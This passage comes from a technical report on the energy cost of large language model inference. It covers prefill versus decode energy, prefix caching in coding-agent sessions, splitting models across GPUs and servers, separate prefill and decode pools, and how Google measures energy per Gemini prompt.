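energy = 276 + 12.5k + 0.359k² + n × (2.04 + 0.0309k)

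where k is the prompt length in thousands of tokens and n is the number of generated tokens. The 276 J is a fixed amount per request. The next two terms are prefill, and the last is decode, which includes reading the context for each new token. For a 300-token answer, slightly shorter than those they tested, the formula gives:

| Prompt | Prefill, proportional part | Prefill, squared part | Decode |
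|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 125 J | 36 J | 705 J |
| 37,000 tokens | 463 J | 491 J | 955 J |
| 100,000 tokens | 1,250 J | 3,590 J | 1,540 J |
| 200,000 tokens | 2,500 J | 14,360 J | 2,470 J |

Prefill overtakes decode at about 37,000 tokens, or at about 26,000 if all the fixed energy belongs to prefill.

On a busy server, this happens with shorter prompts. *Where Should Agents Live?* (2026) gives a simplified condition that treats all prompt tokens as equally expensive. Prefill uses more energy than decode when

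prompt tokens ÷ generated tokens > energy per decoded token ÷ energy per prefilled token

Batching lowers the energy per decoded token much more than the energy per prefilled token. If batching divided the 2.04 J decode figure in Krupp and colleagues' formula by 6.6, the average factor in Yang and Armour's test, prefill would overtake decode at about 12,000 tokens. This is only an illustration, because the factor comes from other models.

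Benchmarks with short prompts capture almost none of these effects. AI Energy Score's text-generation prompts average 369 tokens. If the formula is extended down to that length, prefill takes less than 1% of the energy of a 300-token answer, excluding the fixed amount. With a ten-token answer, prefill would be nearly a fifth, but the squared part would still be only about 1% of prefill. Full-load benchmarks can miss these effects too. Krupp and colleagues report a median of 44 tokens for a set of ML.ENERGY prompts behind EcoLogits, a tool that estimates the energy use of commercial models from the number of tokens they generate.

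An estimate based only on generated tokens is the same for any prompt length. The formula gives about 890 J for a 300-token answer with a very short prompt and 6,650 J with a 100,000-token prompt, a 7.5-fold difference.

### How prefix caching works

Many prompts begin with text that the server has already processed, such as a standard set of instructions or the earlier part of a conversation. With prefix caching, the server keeps the KV cache of that text after a request ends:

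1. When a new request arrives, the server looks for the longest stored beginning that matches the prompt.
2. If it finds one (a hit), it reuses the stored keys and values and prefills only the rest of the prompt.
3. If it finds none (a miss), it prefills the whole prompt and stores the result.
4. When memory runs short, it deletes stored caches that no active request is using (eviction). The next request that needs one of them is a miss.

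Li and colleagues describe two ways to organize the cache. In vLLM, several requests can share the same blocks of the cache. SGLang, another serving program, arranges the cache in a tree that branches wherever two prompts diverge.

The match must start at the first token because a token's keys and values depend on everything before it. It must also be exact. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture* (2026) notes that the server compares token identifiers, not meanings, so changing a date in the first line of a prompt prevents reuse of everything after it.

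A cache kept in GPU memory leaves room for fewer other requests. For Llama 3.1 8B, the cache for a 68,000-token context takes up 8.9 GB. The server can move it to main memory or a solid-state drive, but then has to load it back. This takes about 0.2 seconds from main memory at an assumed 50 GB/s, and 1.8 seconds from a drive at an assumed 5 GB/s. Prefilling the same context again would keep an H100 busy for at least 2.3 seconds at its peak speed. Loading from main memory is therefore much faster than recomputing. Loading from a drive saves little time, but it leaves the GPU free to work on other requests.

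A benchmark of unrelated single requests gives the cache little to reuse beyond any instructions the prompts share. Krupp and colleagues started every prompt with a random number to prevent reuse, because they wanted to measure full prefill. Repeating prompts can cause the opposite error. AI Energy Score runs its prompts ten times, so if someone ran the same procedure on a server with prefix caching, nine of the ten runs could skip most of prefill.

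### Prompt lengths and cache hits in production

Several recent datasets show what coding agents send to language models. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of GitHub Copilot's coding agent in production, where the median prompt has 68,000 tokens, compared with 750 to 1,050 for conversational use. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collects about 350,000 model calls from 43 developers who used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Vartziotis and colleagues analysed ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code. *Heterogeneous LLM Serving with General-Purpose Processing-Near-Memory for Retrieval-Based Sparse Attention* (2026) summarizes three further agent traces.

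| Data | Median prompt | Prompt tokens served from cache | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot agent | 68,000 tokens | 93% | 247 tokens |
| Zhu and colleagues | About 120,000 tokens | 95.7% | 214 tokens |
| Vartziotis and colleagues | 153,000 tokens | 95% | About 390 tokens |
| Three agent traces | 83,000–149,000 tokens | 94–97% | |

Cache hit rates depend on the service and its users. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) reports 99.3% for a company that used Claude Code through Anthropic's service and 86.4% for another model on the company's own server. Nixon and colleagues found that on Chutes, the platform for open models, many requests to two DeepSeek models had no cached tokens, while requests to MiniMax-M2.5 often had a large share of their tokens cached. Partial hits were rare because a request usually either continued an earlier conversation or started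 a new one.

Even with a cache hit rate of 95.7%, misses in Zhu and colleagues' data caused a lot of avoidable prefill, 3.8 times as many tokens as new input did. Most misses came when a user returned after reading, thinking or typing, by which time the provider had often evicted the cache.

### A coding agent over 20 calls

A coding agent calls a model repeatedly. When the model outputs a request for a tool, such as a file search, the agent program runs the tool and sends the model the whole history again with the result added. Suppose the first prompt has 30,000 tokens, close to the median of 31,300 that Vartziotis and colleagues found at the start of a session. If each answer adds 200 tokens and each tool result adds 1,550, the prompt grows by 1,750 tokens per call, about the average growth in Zhu and colleagues' data. The 20th prompt then has 63,250 tokens.

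Without a cache, Krupp and colleagues' formula gives this prefill energy for the 20th call:

12.5 × 63.25 + 0.359 × 63.25² ≈ 2,230 J

With a cache, the server has to prefill only the new tool result and the last token of the previous answer, as *Inside the Trap* (2026) observed in tests with simulated agents. The model still compares those new tokens with the whole context, so the squared part doesn't disappear:

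12.5 × 1.55 + 0.359 × (63.25² − 61.70²) ≈ 89 J

Decode takes about 800 J in both cases. Over all 20 calls, if the first finds nothing in the cache and the other 19 are hits:

| | Without cache | With cache |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens sent | 932,500 | 932,500 |
| Prompt tokens prefilled | 932,500 | 59,450 |
| Prefill | 7.8 Wh | 0.6 Wh |
| Decode, apart from reading the context | 2.3 Wh | 2.3 Wh |
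| Reading the context during decode | 1.6 Wh | 1.6 Wh |
| Fixed energy of the calls | 1.5 Wh | 1.5 Wh |
| Total | 13.2 Wh | 6.0 Wh |

The cache supplies 94% of the prompt tokens and removes 93% of prefill energy, but total energy falls by only 55%. The saving would be 62% without the fixed energy. The fixed energy is the least certain part of the estimate because the researchers inferred it from much longer requests. The saving would be larger on a busy server, where prefill is a bigger share of total energy.

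Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues estimated that a median Copilot request would use 1,788 J without a cache and 669 J with one if Llama 3.1 8B handled it on an H100. A request with only the 5,000 new tokens and no history would use 138 J. Reading the context during decode accounts for 574 J of the 669 J, or 2.3 J per generated token. This is close to the 2.1 J implied by the energy per gigabyte that Bagchi and colleagues measured.

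Their prefill figures are probably too low because the law has no squared term for prefill and is based on measurements of much shorter prompts. At 68,000 tokens, attention in Llama 3.1 8B needs about as many operations as the weights do, so prefill without a cache could take nearly twice the 1,208 J they calculate. Caching would then save more than their factor of 2.7.

### What caching does not remove

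Vartziotis and colleagues tested how caching affects decode. On a server with two H100s, they sent prompts of up to 93,000 tokens one at a time, repeating each prompt so that the second request could use the cache. With gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-8B, prefill on the second request took 0.2% to 9% as long as on the first. The median decode time per token changed by no more than 2%, because the GPU still reads the whole context at every step.

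At about 93,000 tokens, reading the context took 68% of each decode step for Llama 3.3 70B and 45% for gpt-oss-20b, compared with 1% to 3% at about 1,000 tokens. The researchers inferred these shares from timing rather than metering energy, and they had no access to a commercial provider's hardware.

The Llama result is the weaker of the two. The server reloaded the model before 46 of its 48 requests, which emptied the cache, so the Llama runs show how decode slows with context but not the effect of caching. Decode also slowed three times as fast as expected from the size of the cache, perhaps because the model's placement on the GPUs changed between requests. At the expected rate, reading the context would have taken about 41% of each step.

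The same study estimated the energy used for the engineer's ten weeks of work, about a billion tokens. The central estimate was 37 kWh if cached tokens use no energy, 248 kWh if the GPU reads them during decode, and 456 kWh if the server prefills them every time. EcoLogits, which does not count prompts, estimated 10 kWh.

The 248 kWh estimate depends on assumed sizes for Anthropic's models, and the researchers give a range of 105 to 585 kWh. It also depends on the energy used to read the cache. For the smallest assumed sizes, their formula gives 0.22 to 1.26 J per gigabyte, depending on the model, while Bagchi and colleagues' measurements imply about 0.24 J. When the researchers used 0.21 J for every model, the lower estimate fell from 105 to 33 kWh. Reading the context would still account for about 70% of that, so the main conclusion holds even if the 248 kWh estimate is several times too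 high.

Starting each task in a new session would have cut the central estimate by 61%, because most of the context came from earlier tasks. That is an upper limit, since the agent would sometimes have to find the lost information again.

### Measured energy with and without a cache

*Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* reports direct power measurements for Qwen3 30B on the GB10, taken at the board's input with the idle level subtracted. The researchers made 60 calls with a cached prompt and 60 without, at six context lengths. A cached call used 54% as much energy as an uncached one at about 4,000 tokens and 10% as much near 32,000. Without the cache, energy rose more than proportionally with prompt length, as the squared term predicts.

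The saving was much smaller in complete agent tasks. The researchers interrupted agents with a simulated failure and either kept or cleared the cache before the agents recovered. Keeping it reduced the tokens to prefill by 86% but the energy of the recovery by only 8%. The contexts had at most 7,333 tokens, so prefill used only a small part of the measured energy, which also covered generating answers, running tools and waiting. The 8% understates the saving compared with a server that has no prefix cache, because the researchers cleared the cache only once, before the recovery began, and later calls could reuse what the first had stored.

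### When a shorter prompt uses more energy

Developers often try to save tokens by removing old material from an agent's history. In *The Physical Cost of Context*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of doing this on a GB10, running one request at a time. They measured GPU energy above idle and compared the methods' energy use only after checking whether result quality had fallen by more than five percentage points.

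In the first experiment, agents had to find the code relevant to a described problem, with prefix caching off. Some searched for it themselves, and others received ten likely pieces of code at the start. The second group needed 36% fewer calls and used 33% less energy, with no significant loss of quality. When a short summary also replaced the early history, agents made more calls and used 9% more energy than with the ten pieces alone. Turning caching on for agents that had received the code in advance reduced the tokens to prefill by 68%, while the number of prompt tokens did not change significantly.

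In the second experiment, agents tried to fix 100 real software bugs with caching on. One group kept the full history and the other kept only the five latest tool outputs, with a short placeholder for each older one:

| Average per bug | Full history | Five latest outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens sent | 225,600 | 150,500 |
| Share served from cache | About 96% | 53% |
| Prompt tokens prefilled | 10,000 | 70,800 |
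| GPU energy | 1.96 kJ | 4.41 kJ |
| Bugs fixed, out of 100 | 29 | 26 |

Removing old outputs cut the prompt tokens by a third but more than doubled the energy. Each time an output dropped out of the history, the text after it no longer matched the stored version, so the server had to prefill it again. Per bug, the agents sent 75,100 fewer tokens, but the server reused 135,900 fewer, so it prefilled 60,800 more. The agents may also have behaved differently with less history, which could explain some of the extra energy.

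The result depends on how well the cache works. Yu and colleagues estimate that if cache reuse had been less than about 55% of what they observed, removing old outputs would have reduced prefill. Reuse could fall that low on a busy server that evicts caches quickly.

### Counting cached tokens

Cached tokens can make energy per token look very low. In the 20-call example, the agent used 6.0 Wh (21,500 J). The same formula gives 910 J for a chat question with a 1,000-token prompt and a 300-token answer. However, that prompt is shorter than any the researchers tested.

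| | One chat question | 20-call session with cache |
|---|---|---|
| Generated tokens | 300 | 4,000 |
| Prompt tokens, including cached ones | 1,000 | 932,500 |
| Energy | 910 J | 21,500 J |
| Energy per generated token | 3.0 J | 5.4 J |
| Energy per token, prompt and answer | 0.70 J | 0.023 J |

Dividing energy by all tokens makes the session look 30 times as efficient as the chat question, although the session used 24 times as much energy. The agent sent mostly the same text 20 times, and every copy was counted. Vartziotis and colleagues' data contain about 274 tokens of all kinds for every generated token, so dividing by generated tokens instead of all tokens makes energy per token about 274 times as high.

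Token logs can also be incomplete. When Claude Code delegated a subtask to a second agent, the main session's log recorded only that agent's last call, which understated the agent's token use by a factor of ten. Including the missing calls raised the energy estimate for the ten weeks by only about 5%, partly because most of them went to a smaller model.

Measuring energy per task avoids the problem of which tokens to count, but it doesn't distinguish failed tasks from successful ones. *Repeating Work* therefore divides the energy of all runs by the number that finished correctly. After one type of failure, agents that continued from where they had stopped used 1,208 J per run and succeeded in 24 of 30 runs, or 1,510 J per success. Agents that repeated the interrupted step used more energy per run (1,295 J) but succeeded in 27 of 30 runs, or 1,439 J per success.

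## Running one model across many GPUs and servers

A model's weights and the histories it processes share the same GPU memory. In Llama-3-70B, a 100,000-token history takes up 33 GB, on top of 140 GB for the weights. Some models are too large for a single server. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, an open MoE model with 2.8 trillion weights, does not fit on a server with eight B200 GPUs. At half a byte each, its weights would take up 1,400 GB of the server's 1,440 GB, leaving almost no room for KV caches.

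Spreading a model over more GPUs can raise or lower its energy per token. The extra memory allows larger batches, but the GPUs have to exchange data and wait for each other, and they draw static power while they wait.

### Three ways to split a model

| Method | What each GPU holds | What it sends | When it waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of every layer | Partial results, up to twice per layer | At each exchange, for the network and the slowest GPU |
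| Pipeline parallelism | Several complete layers | Its output, to the GPU with the next layers | When no requests have reached its layers |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts in each MoE layer | Tokens to the GPUs that hold their experts, and results back | When other GPUs have more tokens to process |

With tensor parallelism, all the GPUs work on the same token at once. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *InferenceX v2*, count up to two exchanges per layer, which makes 160 per decode step for the 80 layers of Llama-3-70B. Each exchange involves only about 16 KB per request, so with few requests it consists mostly of fixed delay. Suppose that each takes 10 microseconds. On eight H100s, the exchanges then add 1.6 ms to the 5.2 ms needed to read the weights. With 16 GPUs, reading takes 2.6 ms but the exchanges still take at least 1.6 ms:

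eight GPUs: 5.2 + 1.6 = 6.8 ms

16 GPUs: 2.6 + 1.6 = 4.2 ms

The step runs 1.6 times as fast, but twice as many GPUs draw power. If each GPU draws the same power as before, energy per token rises by about 24%.

Tensor parallelism also splits the KV cache, but usually no further than one KV head per GPU. Llama-3-70B has eight KV heads per layer, so it reaches that limit with eight GPUs. With 16 GPUs, pairs of GPUs would normally store the same head, so the server's room for requests would grow by less than the amount of memory added.

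Pipeline parallelism needs fewer exchanges between GPUs than tensor parallelism but can leave GPUs idle for longer. If four H100s each hold a quarter of Llama-3-70B's layers, each needs 10.4 ms to read its 35 GB of weights. A single request passes through them in turn, so each token takes about 42 ms and three of the four GPUs are always waiting. At Vadari's idle reading of 122 W, the three waiting GPUs would together use about 15 J per token. *EnergyLens* (2026), which fits energy formulas to measurements, treats the two methods separately because pipelines keep GPUs powered through idle stages, while tensor parallelism adds communication.

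An operator can fill the pipeline by dividing the requests into four groups, so that each GPU works on a different group at any given time. But each time a GPU reads its weights, it then serves only a quarter of the requests, which reduces the benefit of batching.

The Transformers library, which AI Energy Score uses, can place successive layers on different GPUs. If the project did this for its largest models, their single-request scores include energy from a lot of GPU idle time that a production server would avoid.

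Expert parallelism works best when tokens are spread evenly over the experts. The load evens out in large batches, but in a small batch some GPUs may receive several tokens and others none. Patel and colleagues therefore recommend tensor parallelism for small batches, because every GPU then holds a slice of every expert and does an equal share of the work.

Operators can also split an MoE model's attention work by request, so that each GPU handles attention for its own requests. Chung and colleagues found that this wasted energy in one case. A software limitation forced the 8-bit version of Qwen 3 Coder 480B A35B to split attention by request, while the 16-bit version could use tensor parallelism. The 8-bit version used more time and energy at every batch size, although its weights take up half as much memory. GPUs with short requests had to wait for those with long ones.

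### When adding GPUs saves energy

Chung and colleagues ran the same models on different numbers of GPUs. At a fixed batch limit, adding GPUs raised energy per token in every B200 comparison and in 93% of H100 comparisons. It shortened the time between tokens in all the H100 comparisons but in only 81% of the B200 comparisons, so in the rest the extra B200s used more energy without generating tokens any faster.

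The result can reverse when the extra memory allows a larger batch. GPT-OSS 120B, an open MoE model from OpenAI, had a batch limit of 64 on one H100 when answering hard science questions. On two H100s the limit rose to 2,048, and the lowest energy per token fell by 68%.

The model's weights take up about 65 GB. If the server leaves a tenth of GPU memory unused, one H100 has about 7 GB left for caches and working memory, and two have about 79 GB. Doubling the number of GPUs therefore gives about 11 times as much room for requests. The batch limit rose 32-fold, but the number of requests in progress may have grown by less.

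One B200's 180 GB of memory was enough for a batch limit of 3,072. A second B200 did not allow a more efficient batch, so it only added communication and static power.

The same trade-off appeared with the 8-bit version of Qwen 3 235B A22B Thinking. At equal batch sizes, two B200s used less energy per token than four. But four B200s could run much larger batches. The model's weights take up about 235 GB, so going from two B200s to four raises the remaining memory from 125 GB to 485 GB. With larger batches, four B200s used the least energy per token of any setup tested, about 0.4 J.

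Using more GPUs can also save energy when response time is limited. With at most 50 ms between tokens, the Instruct version of the same model used 33% less energy on eight H100s than on two B200s, because the H100s could run 192 requests within the limit and the B200s only 64.

Once the model fits in memory, extra memory doesn't help if only one request is running. A single-request benchmark on several GPUs therefore includes the extra energy used by splitting the model across them, but not the energy a larger batch would save.

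### Measurements across four servers

Chung and colleagues' comparisons used up to eight GPUs. *TokenPowerBench* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured energy on a cluster of eight servers, each with four 94 GB H100s. Its software combines readings from GPU, processor and memory sensors and can also include the power of the whole server.

They ran Llama 3.1 405B, Falcon 180B and Qwen 480B on 16 GPUs, or four servers, and compared three layouts:

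- four pipeline stages, each split over four GPUs by tensor parallelism
- two pipeline stages, each split over eight GPUs
- tensor parallelism over all 16 GPUs, with no pipeline

Tensor parallelism over all 16 GPUs used the least energy per token in all three workloads (standard load, high concurrency and high throughput). The researchers attribute this to idle GPUs in the layouts that used pipelines. The result is surprising because this layout sends data between servers at every layer, over links that are usually much slower than those inside a server.

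The speeds suggest that the GPUs spent much of their time waiting. At 16 bits per weight, Llama 3.1 405B generated about 48 tokens per second in the largest batch. Reading memory at 3.35 TB/s each, 16 GPUs could read the 810 GB of weights in 15 ms, fast enough to generate 66 tokens per second for a single request.

The 48 tokens per second must be close to the total for the batch, not the speed of each request. The researchers report about 40 J per token for standard load and over 60 J for high throughput, although their wording could also mean that these figures are differences between layouts. If 60 J is the energy per token, 48 tokens per second implies 2.9 kW, or 180 W per GPU. If each of 32 requests in a batch ran at 48 tokens per second, the GPUs would need 92 kW, but 16 H100s can draw only about 11 kW.

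These results show that long pipelines can waste energy, but they do not reliably predict the energy per token of a well-tuned service. The layouts could rank differently with full pipelines or a slower network.

*TokenPowerBench* also varied batch size and prompt length. As the batch grew from 32 to 1,024 requests, energy per token fell by a factor of two to three. For a 70-billion-parameter model, it fell by about 25% between 32 and 256. The test did not include batches smaller than 32, where energy per token falls most steeply.

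For Llama 3 70B, energy per token roughly tripled as prompts grew from about 2,000 to 10,000 tokens. The increase was smaller for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Niu, Zhang and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to prefill, so this result does not test the 1/W law, which concerns how many requests fit in memory during decode.

### Separate servers for prefill and decode

When prefill and decode share a GPU, a long prompt can delay every answer in progress. Many large services avoid this by using separate groups of GPUs, or pools, as *DualScale* (2026) describes:

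1. A prefill server processes the prompt.
2. It sends the KV cache to a decode server.
3. The decode server adds the request to its batch and generates the answer.

The operator can choose the number of GPUs and their clock speed separately for each pool. Separate pools create extra network traffic, however. For Llama-3-70B, sending the 33 GB cache of a 100,000-token prompt takes about 0.08 seconds over eight links of 50 GB/s each. The pools also have to stay in balance. *When Does Disaggregation Pay?* (2026) notes that caches pile up if prefill runs ahead of decode, and decode GPUs sit idle if prefill falls behind.

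Measurements differ on whether running each stage of inference on its own GPU saves energy. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Matter of Stages*, used a server with three L40S GPUs to test four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that accept images as well as text. In one layout, each GPU ran a complete copy of the model. In the other, one GPU encoded images, one did prefill and one did decode. The second layout used 13% to 37% less GPU energy per request at almost the same throughput, but users waited longer on average for the first token.

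At four requests per second, the three complete copies of Qwen3-VL drew 789 W in total and kept all the GPUs busy. With the stages on separate GPUs, encoding drew 107 W, prefill 143 W and decode 262 W, for a total of 512 W. The encoding GPU was busy only 7% of the time and the prefill GPU 21%.

Much of this saving probably comes from batching. Each complete copy decoded about a third of the requests in small batches, while the separate layout decoded all of them in one larger batch. Sending all the traffic to one or two complete copies might also have saved energy, but the researchers always spread it over three.

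Sun and colleagues cite a 2026 study of text-only models by Li and others, in which running prefill and decode on separate GPUs used more energy than running them on shared GPUs. *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* (2025) found that using one prefill worker and one decode worker made serving reasoning models worse, partly because moving the cache took time. Reasoning models write long answers, so a fixed one-to-one split can leave the prefill worker with little to do.

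Energy savings measured when prefill and decode share GPUs may not carry over when they run on separate GPUs. In *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026), limiting the power and clock speed of the GPUs running a 70-billion-parameter model raised tokens per joule by 44% when the two phases shared GPUs, but by only 4% when they were separated.

Chen and colleagues simulated larger fleets with *inference-fleet-sim* and calculated that running prefill and decode on separate GPUs would cut the cost of serving Azure traffic by 35% to 46%. The cheapest arrangement used older A100s for prefill and H100s for decode. Moving the cache between GPUs delays the first token, so separation could not meet a 100 ms limit for that token. The cost saving depends on GPU prices, so the energy saving could be quite different.

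### Expert parallelism across a rack

For a large MoE model, operators can spread the experts over dozens of GPUs instead of running several complete copies. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion weights, which take up 671 GB at one byte each. With 32 B200s, an operator could run four copies on eight GPUs each or one copy on all 32:

| | Four copies | One copy |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on each GPU | 84 GB | 21 GB |
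| Time to read them at 8 TB/s | 10.5 ms | 2.6 ms |
| Memory left on each GPU | 96 GB | 159 GB |

If the batch is large enough to use all the experts, the single copy reads a quarter as much weight data per step for the same total number of requests. It also leaves more room for caches. In practice, the saving is somewhat smaller because each GPU usually holds its own copy of the attention weights.

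The network limits how far a model can be spread across GPUs, because every mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer sends tokens to other GPUs and back. Most servers join eight GPUs with fast NVLink connections. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 extends NVLink to a rack of 72 GPUs, with 900 GB/s per GPU in each direction. Patel and colleagues put ordinary links between servers at 50 to 100 GB/s per GPU.

InferenceX, a benchmark run by the research firm SemiAnalysis, compared these systems. When running DeepSeek R1 at 60 tokens per second for each user, the rack generated almost three times as many tokens per GPU as B200 servers. At 130 tokens per second, the advantage almost disappeared because batches were small enough to run well on eight GPUs.

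That crossover can move as software changes. In May 2026, SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* reported that the GB200 NVL72 rack had up to 4.4 times the throughput per GPU of the B200 servers at 125 tokens per second. Both systems ran prefill and decode separately, used several servers and applied multi-token prediction, a form of speculative decoding in which the model drafts its own next tokens. The B200 servers communicated over Ethernet, with one eighteenth of the rack's bandwidth per GPU.

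SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on Kimi K2.5* reports that Kimi K2.5, another large MoE model, peaked at 12,587 tokens per second per GPU on the GB200 NVL72 rack and 4,021 on a single B200 server. The best result on the rack spread the experts over eight decode GPUs, while the best result on the B200 server spread them over four. Much of the benefit therefore appeared with the experts spread over only a small part of the rack.

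Some ways of splitting work over many GPUs can also waste throughput. Quilici and colleagues tested MiniMax M3 on four GB200s with 40 coding-agent sessions. Splitting attention by request gave 0.60 times the throughput of plain tensor parallelism. Each GPU had a private part of the cache, so when a session's next request went to a different GPU, that GPU had to prefill the whole history. In a similar test with 32 sessions, the server found only 29% of prompt tokens in its cache, although 96% could have been there.

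GPUs can also delay each other when they schedule work independently. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, one GPU could keep processing new prompts while the others waited for it to join the next exchange. Forcing regular decode steps between prefills raised output throughput by 141%, but the median wait for the first token rose from 36.5 to 59 seconds.

### From throughput to energy

Throughput per GPU is indirect evidence about energy, because the systems may draw different amounts of power:

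energy per token, new ÷ old = power per GPU, new ÷ old ÷ (throughput per GPU, new ÷ old)

Each GPU in the GB200 rack has a rated power limit of 1,200 W, compared with 1,000 W for the B200. If both ran at these limits, the rack's 3.1-fold throughput advantage with Kimi K2.5 would cut energy per token by a factor of 2.6. Actual power draw could make this factor larger or smaller.

DeepSeek's own traffic figures allow a rough upper limit for a large service. The company's 168 billion tokens a day on 227 servers work out at about 8,600 tokens per second per server. If each of a server's eight GPUs drew no more than 700 W, the limit of an H100, then:

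8 × 700 W ÷ 8,600 tokens per second ≈ 0.65 J per token

The estimate based on DeepSeek's traffic covers GPU energy for both prefill and decode. In Yang and Armour's single-request test on eight H100s, even the most efficient MoE configuration used 9.8 J per token, about 15 times as much. The models and workloads differ, and DeepSeek's traffic figures are self-reported, but the gap is too large for the power assumption to explain.

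NVIDIA publishes much larger gains for its newest systems. Its *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* says software improvements raised performance per watt on DeepSeek V4 by up to five times in one month. NVIDIA also reports that its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack delivers up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the earlier GB300 NVL72, at 160 tokens per second per user on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Both figures come from the vendor, and SemiAnalysis had not finished reviewing the second. Comparing systems at a single high speed can also exaggerate the general difference, because the older system may reach that speed only with very small batches.

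Few studies have directly measured energy use across several servers. *TokenPowerBench* covers 16 GPUs, but its throughput is too low to represent a busy service. Sun and colleagues measured separate stages within one server. Niu, Zhang and colleagues say that MLPerf Power also concentrates on single servers.

InferenceX could fill much of this gap. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* lists chip power readings and joules per token among the data it records, and its tests include separate prefill and decode pools and wide expert parallelism. But some of its energy figures are calculated from a power budget instead of measured during the run. SemiAnalysis' *Energy per token* explains that "all-in provisioned" figures divide a facility's power budget by the token rate, while measured figures cover only the chips. *InferenceX v2* uses provisioned power to compare the energy use of NVIDIA and AMD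 chips, so its results are closer to throughput per unit of reserved power than to measured energy use.

### Services that decode one request at a time

Some multi-server services deliberately use a batch size of 1. SemiAnalysis tested TileRT, a program that handles one request at a time on eight B200s, in an August 2026 article in its *InferenceX Articles*. A shared pool of prefill servers can supply both these machines and ordinary decode servers that run large batches. Xiaomi and Z.ai use TileRT for premium fast versions of their models.

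TileRT generated up to 494 tokens per second for one user with GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model. Each B200 GPU is limited to 1,000 W, so the decode server would use at most 16 J per token at that speed. SemiAnalysis did not report the server's actual energy use.

Fast responses reduce throughput in conventional serving too. In one configuration, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut throughput per GPU from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second. If power per GPU stayed the same, each token would take about 30 times as much energy. A single-request benchmark can therefore be a reasonable guide to the energy use of a premium fast service, even when the provider runs thousands of GPUs.

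### Sending short and long requests to different servers

An operator can also divide requests by length. One pool of servers accepts only short requests and runs large batches, while another has room for long contexts and runs smaller batches. In *The 1/W Law*, Chen and colleagues modelled this arrangement for Llama 3.1 70B on H100s at 1,000 requests per second and compared it with a single pool with a 64K-token context window.

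| Traffic | Short-request limit | Power compared with one pool, simple split | Power compared with one pool, optimized split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 4K tokens | 55% | 40% |
| LMSYS chatbot conversations | 1.5K tokens | 58% | 45% |

The optimized split gives 2.5 times as many tokens per joule for Azure and 2.2 times for LMSYS. It uses FleetOpt, the same researchers' method, which also adjusts how requests near the limit overflow between pools.

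The gain is large partly because the baseline reserves memory for the full 64K tokens for every request, although 89% of the Azure requests fit within 4K. Splitting the traffic would probably save much less than the model predicts if the baseline instead assigned memory as requests grow, as vLLM does.

Separate pools for long and short requests could still have some benefit, because they keep a few long requests from taking memory that many short ones could use and make each GPU's work more even. But a lightly used long-request pool still draws power, and two pools are less flexible than one when the mix of requests changes.

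The model also assumes steady traffic and counts only output tokens, leaving out prefill energy. Chen and colleagues expect less benefit for agents, whose long requests need the less efficient pool no matter where the operator sets the limit. In their agent-heavy example, 26% of requests exceed 8K tokens, and the long-request pool uses most of the GPU time.

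## From GPU readings to reported energy per query in production

Most of the measurements so far cover only GPUs. Companies that report energy per query usually count more equipment, which raises the figure, but they also run much larger batches than a single-request benchmark does, which lowers it. A company's figure can therefore be higher or lower than a benchmark's.

### What a GPU reading leaves out

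Besides GPUs, a server has host processors, main memory, fans and power supplies. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025) gives a maximum power of 10.2 kW for NVIDIA's DGX H100, a server with eight GPUs. The GPUs' power limits add up to only 5.6 kW.

Outside the server, operators keep spare machines running for traffic spikes and breakdowns, and switches carry data between servers. The building uses energy for cooling and power conversion, which operators express as power usage effectiveness (PUE):

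PUE = total energy of the data centre ÷ energy of its computing equipment

energy per query = (GPUs + hosts + idle machines + network) × PUE

Google's data centres average a PUE of 1.09. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*, which estimates the energy use of commercial models, assumes a US average of 1.45 by default. Using 1.45 instead of 1.09 raises the estimate by a third.

Researchers disagree about how much energy to count for the network inside the data centre. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, treat it as negligible for a text prompt. Oviedo and colleagues add 10%, based on an NVIDIA reference design in which switches take about 8% of peak power. A text prompt sends very little data, but switches draw power even when idle, so the estimate depends on whether each prompt is assigned a share of that power.

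### Google's measurement

Elsworth and colleagues, who work at Google, published their study in August 2025. They measured the company's own Gemini service in four steps:

1. List every model behind the Gemini app, including those that only classify prompts or rank answers.
2. Find the machines assigned to each model and read their power at the power supply, including the time they spend idle.
3. Multiply by the PUE of the site.
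4. Divide by the number of prompts each model handled over a day or longer.

The median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 Wh:

| Component | Energy per prompt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Active accelerators (GPUs and Google's own TPU chips) | 0.14 Wh | 58% |
| Host processors and memory | 0.06 Wh | 25% |
| Idle machines | 0.02 Wh | 10% |
| Cooling and power conversion | 0.02 Wh | 8% |

The total is 1.72 times the energy used by the active accelerators. It excludes training, data storage, users' devices and the networks outside Google's data centres.

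Other rules of thumb are similar. According to Elsworth and colleagues, AI Energy Score suggests adding 30% for the host and using a PUE of 1.2, for a combined factor of 1.56. Google's components, excluding idle machines, give the same factor. Journalists at MIT Technology Review doubled the GPU energy.

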